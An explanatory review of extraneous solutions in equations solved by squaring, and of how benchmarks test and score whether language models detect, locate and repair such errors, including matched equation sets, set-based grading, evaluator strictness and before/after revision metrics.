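# Measuring whether language models find and fix their own errors: extraneous solutions and the scoring of self-correction

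## What is an extraneous solution, and what counts as a model correcting itself?

An extraneous solution is a value that solves a transformed version of an equation but not the equation itself. In school algebra, these values can appear when students square both sides to remove a square root. Students usually catch them by substituting each value into the original equation and discarding the ones that fail. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also mistake extraneous solutions for real ones when they do algebra. Whether a model makes this check, and whether it withdraws a wrong answer after giving one, are part of a wider question in AI research about whether language models can find and fix their own errors.

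### Why squaring adds solutions

Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x² = x + 6, so x² − x − 6 = 0, which factors as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0. This leaves two candidates (values not yet tried in the original equation), 3 and −2. Substituting 3 gives √9 = 3, which is true. Substituting −2 gives √4 = −2, which is false because √ means the non-negative root, so the only solution is 3.

If A = B, then A² = B². The converse fails because A² = B² is equivalent to (A − B)(A + B) = 0, which holds when A = B or A = −B. The value −2 comes from the second case, because it solves −√(x + 6) = x.

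Squaring both sides of an equation discards their signs. Illustrative Mathematics' classroom exercise *Radical Equations* shows this with the equations √(2x + 1) − 5 = −2 and √(2x + 1) + 5 = 2. Isolating the root gives √(2x + 1) = 3 in the first and √(2x + 1) = −3 in the second. Squaring turns both into 2x + 1 = 9, so x = 4. This value solves the first equation but not the second, whose left side comes to 8. The two derivations are identical from the squared line onwards, so even careful algebra after that point can't distinguish them. Cubing doesn't cause this problem, because two real numbers with equal cubes are equal.

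Whether −2 counts as extraneous depends partly on a convention. Gkioulekas (2020) recounts in *Solving parametric radical equations with depth 2 rigorously* that textbooks took up equations of this kind around 1860, when √a could still mean either root and −2 would have been a valid solution. It became extraneous once mathematicians reserved the sign for the positive root. Gkioulekas also gives a condition that makes substitution unnecessary: √f = g holds exactly when f = g² and g ≥ 0. In the running example, the second requirement is x ≥ 0, which rules out −2. Test designers therefore can't treat a missing substitution as proof that a model skipped the check, because the model may have written "x must be non-negative" before squaring.

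Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, classify the steps of a written solution by how they change which values satisfy the equation. An equivalent step, such as adding the same term to both sides, keeps exactly the same solutions. A candidate-generating step, such as squaring both sides or multiplying them by an expression that may be zero, keeps every true solution but may add false ones. They accept a candidate-generating step only if the written solution later tests every candidate in the original equation. Otherwise, they treat the missing test as an unresolved obligation and mark the step invalid.

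Other steps lose solutions. Dividing x² = 2x by x leaves x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0. Substituting 2 into the original equation confirms that it is a solution but doesn't reveal that 0 is missing. A model could therefore check every candidate correctly and still return an incomplete answer.

### Why the domain is not enough

Checking whether a candidate lies in the domain, the set of values for which every root and fraction in the equation is defined, is quicker than substitution but can miss extraneous solutions when the equation contains square roots. The running example is defined for every x ≥ −6, which includes the extraneous solution −2. The domain check is enough for fractions, because clearing denominators can add false candidates only where a denominator is zero. For example, multiplying x/(x − 2) = 2/(x − 2) by x − 2 gives x = 2, where both fractions are undefined. *RLAD*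 (2025), a work on training models to discover reusable hints, advises discarding roots that make a denominator zero and also roots that fail the original equation.

A harder equation shows how far the domain can mislead: √(x + 2) − √(x − 3) = 3. Both roots exist when x ≥ 3. Squaring gives

(x + 2) − 2√((x + 2)(x − 3)) + (x − 3) = 9,

which simplifies to x − 5 = √(x² − x − 6). Squaring again gives x² − 10x + 25 = x² − x − 6, so 9x = 31 and x = 31/9, or about 3.44. That is in the domain. But x + 2 is then 49/9 and x − 3 is 4/9, so the left side of the original equation equals 7/3 − 2/3 = 5/3, well short of 3. There is no solution. (The *sum* 7/3 + 2/3 is 3, so 31/9 solves the equation with the minus sign flipped.) The condition that would have excluded it is x − 5 ≥ 0, which appears only halfway through the algebra. Gkioulekas makes this point about equations with two radicals generally: the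 constraints that remove false candidates are not apparent from the equation as first written.

We can also see the result without solving the equation. The difference between the two roots is largest at x = 3, where it is √5 (about 2.24), and it shrinks from there.

The equation comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLook*, a method that spends extra computation where a model's confidence drops. In their example, the most common answer from 512 attempts is 31/9, reached by algebra that they call "mechanically flawless". They attribute the failure to unchecked boundaries and describe the successful run as anticipating "domain violations", which is odd because the candidate solution violates no domain. The example is a hand-condensed summary of a run, so it illustrates the error well but doesn't show how often models make it.

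### An error with no wrong line

Suppose a model is asked to solve √(x + 6) = x and answers "3 and −2". Every line of its algebra may follow from the one before, and the derivation correctly shows that if x solves the original equation, then x is 3 or −2. The model's mistake is presenting these candidates as solutions without checking them.

In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026) built a library of small programs that step in when a model is about to repeat a common mistake. They list missing verification separately from arithmetic slips and sign errors, and give it the highest priority in their mathematics library. The entry uses this same equation, with {−2, 3} as the wrong submission.

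An arithmetic slip leaves a false statement on the page, so a checker can find it without using the problem statement. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) built such a checker in *Catch It Where It Happens*. It extracts equations as a model writes them and tests each identity numerically, using 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time per check. Its filters are designed to skip equations that set a condition to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, since those are not meant to hold for every x. This kind of checker is suited to catching wrong signs and incorrect expansions, but it can't detect a substitution that the model left out.

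An extraneous solution is among the easiest errors to detect, because checking for one only takes substituting each candidate into the original equation once. The checker doesn't need an answer key and doesn't have to reread the derivation.

### Noticing, finding and fixing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into three abilities. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, localisation is finding the first wrong step, and repair (which Li calls "correction") is producing a correct replacement.

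In the running example, detection is the main task. Localisation is slightly artificial because no line is false. One could place the error at the squaring step, as the rule of Mazdarani and Toxtli does, or at the final line, which presents the candidates as solutions. Repair usually amounts to crossing out −2, so results about repair from ordinary arithmetic, where the solver has to recompute something, apply only loosely here.

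Crossing out a candidate that fails substitution is not always safe either. Suppose the model had misfactored the quadratic as (x − 2)(x + 3). Its candidates would be 2 and −3, and both would fail substitution. A model that treated every failure as an extraneous solution would then wrongly conclude that the equation has no solutions. Substitution shows that a candidate doesn't solve the equation, but not whether it came from squaring or from a mistake.

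Li's experiment suggests that a model's ability to detect its errors can be separate from its ability to repair them. The experiment tested three older models on grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and repaired 29.1%. Li suggests that some models repair more errors than they notice because they solve the problem again and happen to get it right.

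The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. Li measured detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. The prompts also differ in wording, which may account for some of the gap. The detection prompt shows "this solution to a math problem" without indicating whose it is, while the repair prompt refers to "your previous solution". Still, a right answer on the second attempt is weak evidence that the model noticed anything wrong with the first.

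### Where the revision happens

Experiments on self-correction place the model in one of three situations, and a result from one need not hold in another.

A model may revise its work within a single response. Most current models write out intermediate work before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Reasoning models are trained to produce long traces, which often revisit earlier steps. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) studies this kind of revision by planting one error in the opening of a solution and letting the model write the rest.

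Alternatively, a new message prompts the model to review its answer after it has finished. Li's repair prompt works this way, as does a prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which gives the model its own reasoning as numbered steps and requests the number of the first critical error, or 0 if there is none.

The model may instead judge a solution that someone else supplies. Mazdarani and Toxtli give it an equation with a complete worked solution and ask whether the final answer is right, whether the whole derivation is valid, and which step fails first. Strictly, this is not self-correction, because the model has no answer of its own to revise, but it does measure abilities that self-correction seems to need.

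Within a single response, correcting an error also differs from never making one. *Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) prints a model's solution of x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. The model squares, obtains 1 and 5, substitutes both, finds that 1 would require 1 = 7, and answers 5. This solution is complete and correct, but it contains no self-correction because the model never gave 1 as an answer. If it had first given "x = 1 or x = 5" as its answer and then withdrawn the 1, the same substitution would have been a correction, though the text might have differed by only half a sentence.

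### Whose information it was

Intrinsic self-correction is revision with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. Substituting −2 into the original equation is intrinsic because the equation is part of the question, and it shows conclusively whether −2 is a solution. Many tasks offer no comparable test, so equations solved by squaring are unusually favourable to a model working alone.

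Telling a model that its answer is wrong counts as outside feedback, even without any mathematics. When the answer contains two candidate solutions, this nearly gives away the correct one, because if "3 and −2" is wrong, the obvious next guess is to drop one of them. The same message helps less on harder problems. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong. Hints from an automatic detector about where the error lay raised this slightly, to between 19% and 20%.

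The model can also generate its own hints about where the error is, and the revision then remains intrinsic. When Li tried this, the repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li concludes that such hints hurt every model tested, but the remaining model, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired 8 of 30 errors with the hint and 5 without it, a sample too small to show whether the hint helped or hurt.

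Revision inside a single trace can also depend on outside help. When the checker that Elimelech and colleagues built finds a false identity, their system deletes whatever the model wrote after it and appends a correction phrased as the model's own reasoning, beginning "Wait, the line above is not correct". The model then continues from there, and anyone reading the finished trace would think it had caught the error itself. Across three models, this raised accuracy on symbolic mathematics problems by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

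## How can a test show whether a model checks for extraneous solutions?

A model that correctly answers 3 to √(x + 6) = x may have substituted both candidates, 3 and −2, into the equation, or it may have followed a habit such as "drop the negative root". To distinguish the two, a test must include equations for which the habit and the check give different answers.

### A matched set of equations

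The equation √(x + 6) = −x pairs well with the running example. Squaring it also gives x² = x + 6, so the candidates are again 3 and −2. But now the answer is −2, because √4 = 2 = −(−2), while 3 fails because √9 is 3, not −3. Since both problems lead to the same squared equation, that equation alone isn't enough to determine which candidate is correct.

Two more equations vary the number of candidates that are solutions. Squaring √(3x − 2) = x gives x² − 3x + 2 = 0, and both candidates, 1 and 2, satisfy the original. For √(2x + 1) + 5 = 2, from the Illustrative Mathematics exercise, the only candidate is 4, which does not satisfy the equation. The table shows the answers some plausible shortcuts would produce, with a cross next to each wrong answer.

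| Method | √(x + 6) = x | √(x + 6) = −x | √(3x − 2) = x | √(2x + 1) + 5 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute every candidate | 3 | −2 | 1, 2 | none |
| Keep every candidate in the domain | 3, −2 ✗ | 3, −2 ✗ | 1, 2 | 4 ✗ |
| Drop negative candidates | 3 | 3 ✗ | 1, 2 | 4 ✗ |
| Keep only the largest candidate | 3 | 3 ✗ | 2 ✗ | 4 ✗ |
| Answer "none" if the isolated root equals something with a minus sign, otherwise drop negative candidates | 3 | none ✗ | 1, 2 | none |

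The last shortcut gets three of the four equations right and fails on the other only because −x is positive when x is negative. The test should therefore score the four equations as a set, not separately. A solver that kept a random selection of the candidate solutions would get all four equations right about once in 128 attempts.

A tester can write as many equations of this pattern as they want. For any numbers p and q, squaring √((p + q)x − pq) = x gives (x − p)(x − q) = 0. At x = p the expression under the root equals p², so the square root is |p|, and p is a solution exactly when it is not negative. "Drop the negative root" is therefore a correct rule for equations of this form, so even a thousand of them would not expose a model that relies on it.

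Putting −x on the right reverses the rule, and replacing x with x − k shifts it. For example, replacing x with x − 2 in the running example gives √(x + 4) = x − 2. Its candidates are 5 and 0, and the extraneous one, 0, is no longer negative. In √(x − 1) = x − 3, both candidates, 2 and 5, are positive, and 2 is extraneous.

If a current frontier model failed such a set, arithmetic would be an unlikely cause. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gave ten language models 220 long sums and products. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, missing three problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed four and Gemini 4 Argon missed 13. All three models' errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Substituting 2 into √(x − 1) = x − 3 is far easier. Smaller models may well make arithmetic errors (Qwen3.5-0.8B got at most 23 of the 220 right), so a test that includes them needs a control question, such as whether x = 2 satisfies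 the equation.

### What should count as a check

A solver can pass the whole set without substituting anything, by requiring the side opposite the isolated root to be non-negative. Sometimes it can also count the solutions in advance. *Paramathematical notions and Klein's Plan B* (2023) discusses an exam question about the equation √x + √(2x + 1) = 3. The left side grows with x, so the equation has exactly one solution, but squaring twice yields two candidates, about 1.26 and 50.74. The paper can conclude only that one student who gave a faulty answer "most likely" did not substitute back. An examiner who sees a model's wrong answer also has to guess whether the model skipped the check.

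Marking the working as well as the answer makes it easier to tell whether a solver checked for extraneous solutions. *Klein's double discontinuity revisited* (2013) takes this approach to √(2x + 12) − 1 = x, whose candidates are √11 and −√11 and whose only solution is √11. Its marking scheme divides the solution into seven subtasks, one of which is to infer x ≥ −1 from the isolated equation. Some students stopped at ±√11. Others substituted both values and kept √11, which counted as only a partial solution of that subtask, even though the scheme's explanation accepts substitution when the student gives an explicit argument. Anyone testing language models has to decide beforehand how to score substitution, or they will mistake a difference in style for a difference in checking.

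Writing down the right condition is not enough either. *CAP-CoT* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints a solution of √(x − 1) = x − 3 that begins by stating x ≥ 3, finds the candidates 2 and 5, and then answers "2, 5" without using the condition to rule out 2. A grader that searched the text for a domain condition would credit this solution with a check. The paper gives a single example and does not report how often the error occurs.

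In their method, a second prompt has the same model write a deliberately flawed solution, and a third has it compare the two solutions and write feedback. The system then condenses that feedback into standing instructions for the solver. One instruction is to check each candidate solution after any step that can introduce extraneous ones. In the printed example, the solver then discards 2 and substitutes 5. With GPT-4o-mini, the full method raised accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 82.5% to 87.2%, but those figures cover all kinds of problems in MATH.

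If the instructions include a reminder to check, a test shows whether a model can check on request, but not whether it checks unprompted. The Illustrative Mathematics exercise tells students, "Be sure to check your solutions", and the hint from *RLAD* about discarding roots is a similar reminder. Running the matched set with and without a reminder would separate the two, because a model that passes only with the reminder is able to check but doesn't do so unprompted.

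A written substitution is also weak evidence of checking on its own, since models can learn its form from their training text. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reproduces a web page that solves x + 7 = 10, substitutes 3, obtains 10 = 10 and declares the answer valid. The page also shows a student who wrongly answers 2, gets 9 = 10 and has to start again. A model could copy the ending of the successful example on every problem. If a test includes equations with a candidate solution that fails, a model that routinely writes "both sides are equal" will be wrong on those equations.

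### Grading the answer as a set

The correct response to √(x + 6) = x is the set {3}. An answer of {3, −2} is wrong because it includes an extraneous solution, but a grader that only looks for a 3 in the response would pass it. A useful grader checks for both extraneous solutions kept and true solutions dropped, and records the two errors separately. A model that never checks its solutions will keep extraneous ones on most of the matched set, while a model that reflexively discards something will drop a true solution on √(3x − 2) = x, where 1 and 2 are both valid.

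McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Correctly Interpret Equations with Errors?*, built a two-way comparison of this kind for a physics olympiad. They used Z3, a program that checks whether one formula logically follows from another. One list of equations entails a second if every equation in the second follows from some equation in the first, and two lists match only if each entails the other. The list "x = 3, x = −2" entails "x = 3", but "x = 3" does not entail "x = −2", so the extra value makes the match fail. Repeating or reordering equations does not affect whether the lists match.

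They had more trouble reading the answers. They asked language models to extract equations from 200 typed student responses, and the best accuracy was 88%, below the 96.5% they wanted. One student typed "plusminus root", which the models correctly read as two equations but wrote in a notation the checker could not process. The study used students' answers and older open models, so the error rate may not apply to a model's own neatly formatted answer. But a grader still has to read an answer such as "x = ±√11" as two values, and a test can avoid most of the trouble by requiring a plain list.

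The grader must also check candidates against the original equation. Candidates come from solving the squared equation, so they all satisfy it if the algebra is right. Putting −2 into x² = x + 6 gives 4 = 4, which looks like a successful check but doesn't show that −2 solves the original equation. A model that tests its candidates in the squared equation, or in any later line of the derivation, will accept all of them, and so will a grading script that stores the problem in its squared form.

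Exact arithmetic doesn't help with this. Mohsenvand's system, which pairs a small model with conventional code to solve polynomial equations, substitutes rational roots back in and tests pairs of irrational roots by Vieta's relations, which link the sum and product of the roots to the coefficients. In a trial with deliberately inserted mistakes, these checks rejected all 200 wrong roots. But √11 and −√11 in the exam question above would both pass the Vieta check, because their sum is 0 and their product is −11, as x² − 11 = 0 requires. The check would confirm that both are roots of the polynomial, but not that both are solutions to the original question.

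The grader also needs stated conventions that only real numbers count and that √ means the non-negative root. If an equation contains a parameter, a list of values may not be a complete answer, because a candidate can be genuine for some values of the parameter and extraneous for others, as Gkioulekas notes. For example, squaring √x = a gives x = a², which is a solution when a ≥ 0 and extraneous when a < 0, so "x = a²" is incomplete without the condition. Such equations could make good test items, since the solver can't settle them by trying one number.

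### The nearest existing test of solvers

No public benchmark appears to report how often language models give the correct solution set for equations with extraneous solutions. The closest is the set of "diagnostic" problems in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, by Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025). They divide reasoning into five skills (calculation, enumeration, simulation, fact retrieval and diagnosis) and test each in four subject areas, with 50 to 200 problems per combination. To make a diagnostic problem, they slightly alter a valid solution, for example by dropping a condition, and ask the model to detect and correct the error. Their templates for mathematics include "domain or legality mistakes".

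Their worked example is √(x + 4) = x − 2, the shifted version of the running example. The solution states x ≥ 2, squares both sides, and gives x = 0 or x = 5. It then continues with "Wait, let's recheck" and discards 0. As in the example from Chen and colleagues, the solution stated the condition before giving the wrong answer, but here it eventually returns to that condition.

The scoring rule makes it hard to measure checking. A diagnostic problem counts as solved only if the answer is correct and the response contains an explicit self-check, which Bai and colleagues associate with phrases such as "wait" and "let's recheck". A solver that applied x ≥ 2 immediately and never proposed 0 might fail for lack of such a phrase. According to an appendix, however, the evaluation uses only the final boxed answer, so it is unclear how the self-check affects the score. Bai and colleagues tested versions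 of the open model Qwen3 with up to 14 billion parameters and plotted accuracy by skill, so their results don't show how the models did on equations with square roots.

### Judging a finished solution

There is more evidence on models that grade worked solutions. Mazdarani and Toxtli accept squaring both sides of an equation only if every candidate solution is tested later in the work. They applied their rules to linear equations with a single solution, of the form ax + b = cx + d, because a program can label every step exactly when the equations are this simple.

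One of their examples is 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual solution subtracts 2x and then 7 from both sides to get 2x = −12, then divides by 2 to get x = −6. They prepared three versions of each solution. The valid version is correct throughout. The wrong-answer version has a planted error, 2x = −10 instead of 2x = −12, which leads to x = −5. The version they call "tricky" contains the same error but still ends with x = −6.

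For each solution, the model judges whether the final answer is right and whether the whole process is right, then gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The tricky version has a right answer but a wrong process, so the first two judgements should differ.

Each version also comes in unusual forms, which take a detour from one of six families. Four families never change the solutions: adding a term to both sides, moving terms to the right, multiplying by a non-zero constant, and dividing by a non-zero constant. The other two, multiplying by an expression that contains x and squaring both sides, can add candidate solutions.

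Squaring 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 gives 16x² + 56x + 49 = 4x² − 20x + 25, which simplifies to 3x² + 19x + 6 = 0, or (3x + 1)(x + 6) = 0. The candidates are −6 and −1/3. Substituting −6 into the original equation makes both sides −17. Substituting −1/3 gives 17/3 on the left and −17/3 on the right, so −1/3 is extraneous. Multiplying the original equation by x instead would add the extraneous candidate 0. Squaring a linear equation is unnecessary, but a solution that does so and then tests both candidates is valid, and the evaluator should accept it.

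Mazdarani and Toxtli tested three open models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning, on 1,080 usual and 1,080 unusual solutions. Each group contained 360 solutions of each version. The models wrongly rejected between 1.7% and 7.8% of the valid usual solutions. Among the valid unusual solutions, GPT-OSS wrongly rejected 75.6%, Qwen3 83.9% and Phi-4 85.3%. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on the unusual solutions.

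| Model | Question | Valid | Wrong answer | Tricky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Is the answer right? | 72.5 | 88.6 | 67.8 |
| | Is the process valid? | 24.4 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | Which step fails first? | 24.7 | 23.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Is the answer right? | 90.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| | Is the process valid? | 16.1 | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| | Which step fails first? | 16.1 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Is the answer right? | 56.4 | 90.3 | 56.9 |
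| | Is the process valid? | 14.7 | 91.4 | 84.2 |
| | Which step fails first? | 14.7 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

The process scores on flawed solutions were mostly around 70% or higher, but they need to be compared with how often the models rejected valid solutions. GPT-OSS rejected about 72% of the invalid processes and 75.6% of the valid ones. Qwen3 also rejected valid solutions more often than invalid ones. An "invalid" verdict from either model therefore gave almost no information about whether an unusual solution contained an error. Mazdarani and Toxtli describe the models as sensitive to the template, meaning that they seem to treat the first unfamiliar step as a mistake.

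Unreadable responses count as wrong, so some of these "rejections" could be formatting failures. But formatting failures can't explain the result for Qwen3. It judged the final answer correctly on 90.3% of the same valid solutions, so at most a tenth of its responses can have been unreadable.

Finding the wrong step was harder still. Across all versions, accuracy on this question fell from 98.1% on usual solutions to 24.1% on unusual ones for GPT-OSS, from 86.0% to 14.4% for Qwen3 and from 95.9% to 19.8% for Phi-4. Unusual working also affected judgements of the final answer. On tricky solutions, where the final answer is always right, Phi-4 recognised it as right 99.4% of the time with usual working but 56.9% with unusual working, although it could have checked the answer by substituting one number into a linear equation.

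Mazdarani and Toxtli report an overall process score of 54.1% for GPT-OSS on unusual solutions, but the score's three equally weighted parts average 56.1%, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. The false-rejection rate is 75.6% in both their text and their results.

### What the squaring family would add

Mazdarani and Toxtli don't report results for squaring alone and leave the breakdown by family to future work. If the families are balanced within each version, about 60 of the valid unusual solutions involve squaring. The models may have rejected nearly all of these, or they may have rejected them no more often than solutions that add 3 to both sides. Every solution in the released data is labeled with its family, so rerunning the test could show which is true.

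Even that breakdown would not show whether a model detects a missing check. The valid solutions that square both sides all substitute their answers back into the original equation, and the planted errors are arithmetic or algebraic. The generator also discards solutions whose checks it can't complete. The benchmark therefore seems to test only whether an evaluator accepts squaring when the check is included.

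A small addition, the same squared solution with the substitution lines deleted, would supply the other half. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, one version would give both −6 and −1/3 as solutions. Another would list both candidates and then answer −6 without giving a reason. The second version has a correct final answer but an invalid process under the squaring rule, so it would be a natural tricky case. An evaluator that accepts the complete solution and rejects both shortened ones would be responding to the check rather than to the unusual look of the squaring.

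The study is also limited to linear equations and three open models of modest size, so it gives little evidence of how the strongest current systems would grade a school radical equation.

### Training and voting

Mazdarani and Toxtli also tried to improve the evaluators by fine-tuning them (training them further on labelled examples). One method used solutions with explanations generated by a program. The other used 4,000 examples whose explanations Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten in richer prose.

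The rewritten explanations worked very well for Phi-4. On unusual solutions, it then judged the process correctly in 93.6% of valid cases, 96.9% of wrong-answer cases and 99.7% of tricky cases. They made Qwen3 far too lenient: it accepted 85.6% of valid solutions but caught only 29.4% of wrong-answer processes and 10.6% of tricky ones. GPT-OSS fell between the two. It accepted 94.7% of valid solutions, up from 24.4%, but caught only 56.7% of tricky processes, down from 72.0%.

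They also tried voting, in which the model judges each solution seven times and the majority answer to each question counts. Combined with the program-generated explanations, voting gave Qwen3 its best results, and the model located the first error correctly in about 80% or more of cases for every version. With the same combination, Phi-4 accepted every unusual solution it saw, scoring 100% on valid and tricky solutions and 0% on wrong-answer ones. Because two thirds of the answers are correct, its overall score for judging final answers was 66.7%, almost the same as the untrained model's 67.9%. Only the scores by version show that it had stopped distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

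Voting without training made judgements of the final answer much worse. GPT-OSS's accuracy on unusual solutions fell from 76.3% to 32.0%. Mazdarani and Toxtli explain that voting reinforces a systematic mistake, but that alone should leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Something else seems to have gone wrong, because after voting, GPT-OSS reported no wrong step in 95.8% of the valid unusual solutions but called the process valid in only 18.6%. The pooled response therefore contradicted itself or lacked a readable verdict for at least 77% of these solutions. Mazdarani and Toxtli ran each fine-tuned variant only once. The training data also contained the same six families as the test, so the gains may not extend to a detour the models have never seen.

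### Step-level benchmarks on harder mathematics

Other benchmarks use more realistic mistakes but lack the exact control that linear equations allow. *ProcessBench* (2024) contains 3,400 solutions that language models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none, and the model being tested has to do the same.

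The annotations show that a solution can reach the correct final answer despite a wrong step. In GSM8K, the grade-school subset, 3.5% of solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. The share rose to 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems. These percentages cover errors of all kinds in solutions from models of 2024 or earlier, so they don't estimate how often models skip a substitution check today.

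An evaluator cannot score well on ProcessBench by always giving the same verdict. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains that the score combines two accuracies: a, the share of correct solutions in which the evaluator flags no step, and b, the share of flawed solutions in which the first step it flags is the annotated one. The score is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low. The Phi-4 variant that accepted everything would score 0, because a would be 100% and b would be 0%.

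*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that in early results, general models prompted to criticise each step often did better than process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. The process reward models mostly failed to carry over to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. The strongest open general model, QwQ-32B-Preview, performed about as well as GPT-4o but worse than the reasoning model o1-mini.

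*Hard2Verify* (2025) raised the difficulty by using solutions from frontier models. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), it contains 200 proofs for 80 olympiad and Putnam competition problems, with a label for every step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the strongest process reward models scored between 0.35 and 0.60 on it. The measure balances accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, so random guessing would score about 0.5. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) extends this testing to undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, with separate parts for writing and verifying proofs.

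An extraneous solution is hard to label under these schemes because annotators could place the error at either the squaring or the final line. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier one. An annotator who blames the squaring therefore has to mark every later line that relies on it as wrong too, while one who blames the final line marks only that line. In ProcessBench, an evaluator must find the earliest error, so it would get no credit if it chose one of these lines and the annotator had chosen the other. Mazdarani and Toxtli avoid the ambiguity by stating their rule for squaring in advance.

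Instructions to evaluators can leave the same gap. The prompt in *NeuReasoner* (2026) lists five kinds of error, including "Domain Violation", such as dividing by zero, and "Dropped Case", such as assuming without proof that x is positive. It then restricts the evaluator's focus to whether a specific statement is false. In the running example, keeping an untested candidate neither violates a domain nor drops a case. The evaluator could still object to the last line as false or as not following from the others, but no item on the list covers a missing substitution.

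### Evaluators that are too strict or too lenient

The false rejections that Mazdarani and Toxtli found are one of two kinds of error an evaluator can make. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluator over-critical if it rejects correct steps and under-critical if it accepts a solution that contains an error. It cites earlier findings that evaluators often lean towards acceptance, especially when they judge their own work, work from related models or solutions by a stronger model.

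The apparent conflict with rejection rates above 75% may come from differences in the solutions. Mazdarani and Toxtli's detours are correct but look strange, while a strong model's mistakes usually come in familiar, fluent prose. An evaluator that judged by familiarity would reject the detours and accept the mistakes. No experiment has tested both on the same evaluator, so this explanation is a conjecture.

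Zhou and colleagues give one example of each failure, both from Qwen3-8B. In the first, a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the evaluator repeats the error without recalculating. In the second, the evaluator objects to a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of which side the solution calls the length. The researchers suspect that the evaluator's verdict is determined before it writes the explanation.

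To test this, the researchers looked at the model's internal activations just before it starts a paragraph about a step. They collected cases in which the same evaluator sometimes caught an error and sometimes missed it, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations. Adding this difference while the model worked made it stricter, and a corresponding adjustment made it more lenient. The stricter setting, when applied to every solution, caught more errors but also rejected more correct work.

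Zhou and colleagues reduced this trade-off by estimating from the activations whether the solution was likely to be correct, then choosing the direction of the adjustment. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.7 points higher on ProcessBench than it did with voting over repeated judgements, using a quarter of the computation. They don't examine missing substitution checks separately. A stricter evaluator might detect an untested candidate, or it might simply reject more solutions that square both sides, including those that test every candidate.

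## How is a revised answer scored?

To score a revision, a grader has to apply the same rule to the model's first answer and the answer it gave after reviewing its work. Many published results reduce these marks to two accuracies, one before the review and one after. The difference between them can hide most of the changes made during the review.

### The four outcomes

Each answer is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. For √(x + 6) = x, whose only solution is 3, they look like this:

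| First answer | Answer after review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | {3} | right answer kept |
| {3} | {3, −2} | right answer lost |
| {3, −2} | {3} | wrong answer repaired |
| {3, −2} | {3, −2} or {−2} | still wrong |

The change in accuracy after revision depends only on the number of repaired answers minus the number of lost ones. If the two numbers are close, accuracy barely changes, however many answers were revised. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both outcomes for a range of open models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers and lost 159. Its accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, although 281 answers had switched between right and wrong.

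A flat score can also mean that review neither corrected any wrong answers nor spoiled any right ones. OLMo-3-7B solved the same 533 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K before and after review.

Readers usually can't recover the four counts from the two accuracies. Reitich (2026) shows this in *Correction and Corruption* with figures from Huang and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems before reviewing its answers and 183 after. Nine answers were wrong at first, so the repair rate could have been anywhere from 0%, with eight right answers lost, to 100%, with 17 lost.

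The counts also depend on which text the grader treats as the revised answer. In some of Zhang's runs, the model had to reply either KEEP or CHANGE, and a changed answer replaced the original only if the reply followed this format. Under that rule, Olmo-3.1-32B's score on GSM8K rose from 47.5% to 48.6%. Grading the answers in the same second replies directly gave 26.8%.

### Confidence Level and Critique Score

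Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, summarise the four outcomes with two rates. The Confidence Level (CL) is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct after review. The Critique Score (CS) is the share of initially wrong answers that are correct after review. If Acc₁ is the accuracy before review and Acc₂ the accuracy after it, then

Acc₂ = Acc₁ · CL + (1 − Acc₁) · CS.

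The first term counts the right answers that the model kept, and the second counts the wrong answers that it repaired.

The names of CL and CS are broader than their definitions. CL doesn't measure how sure a model is, and a model can have a high CS without criticising anything. Other researchers use plainer terms. Zhang calls 1 − CL the harm rate and CS the recovery rate, while Reitich calls them corruption and correction.

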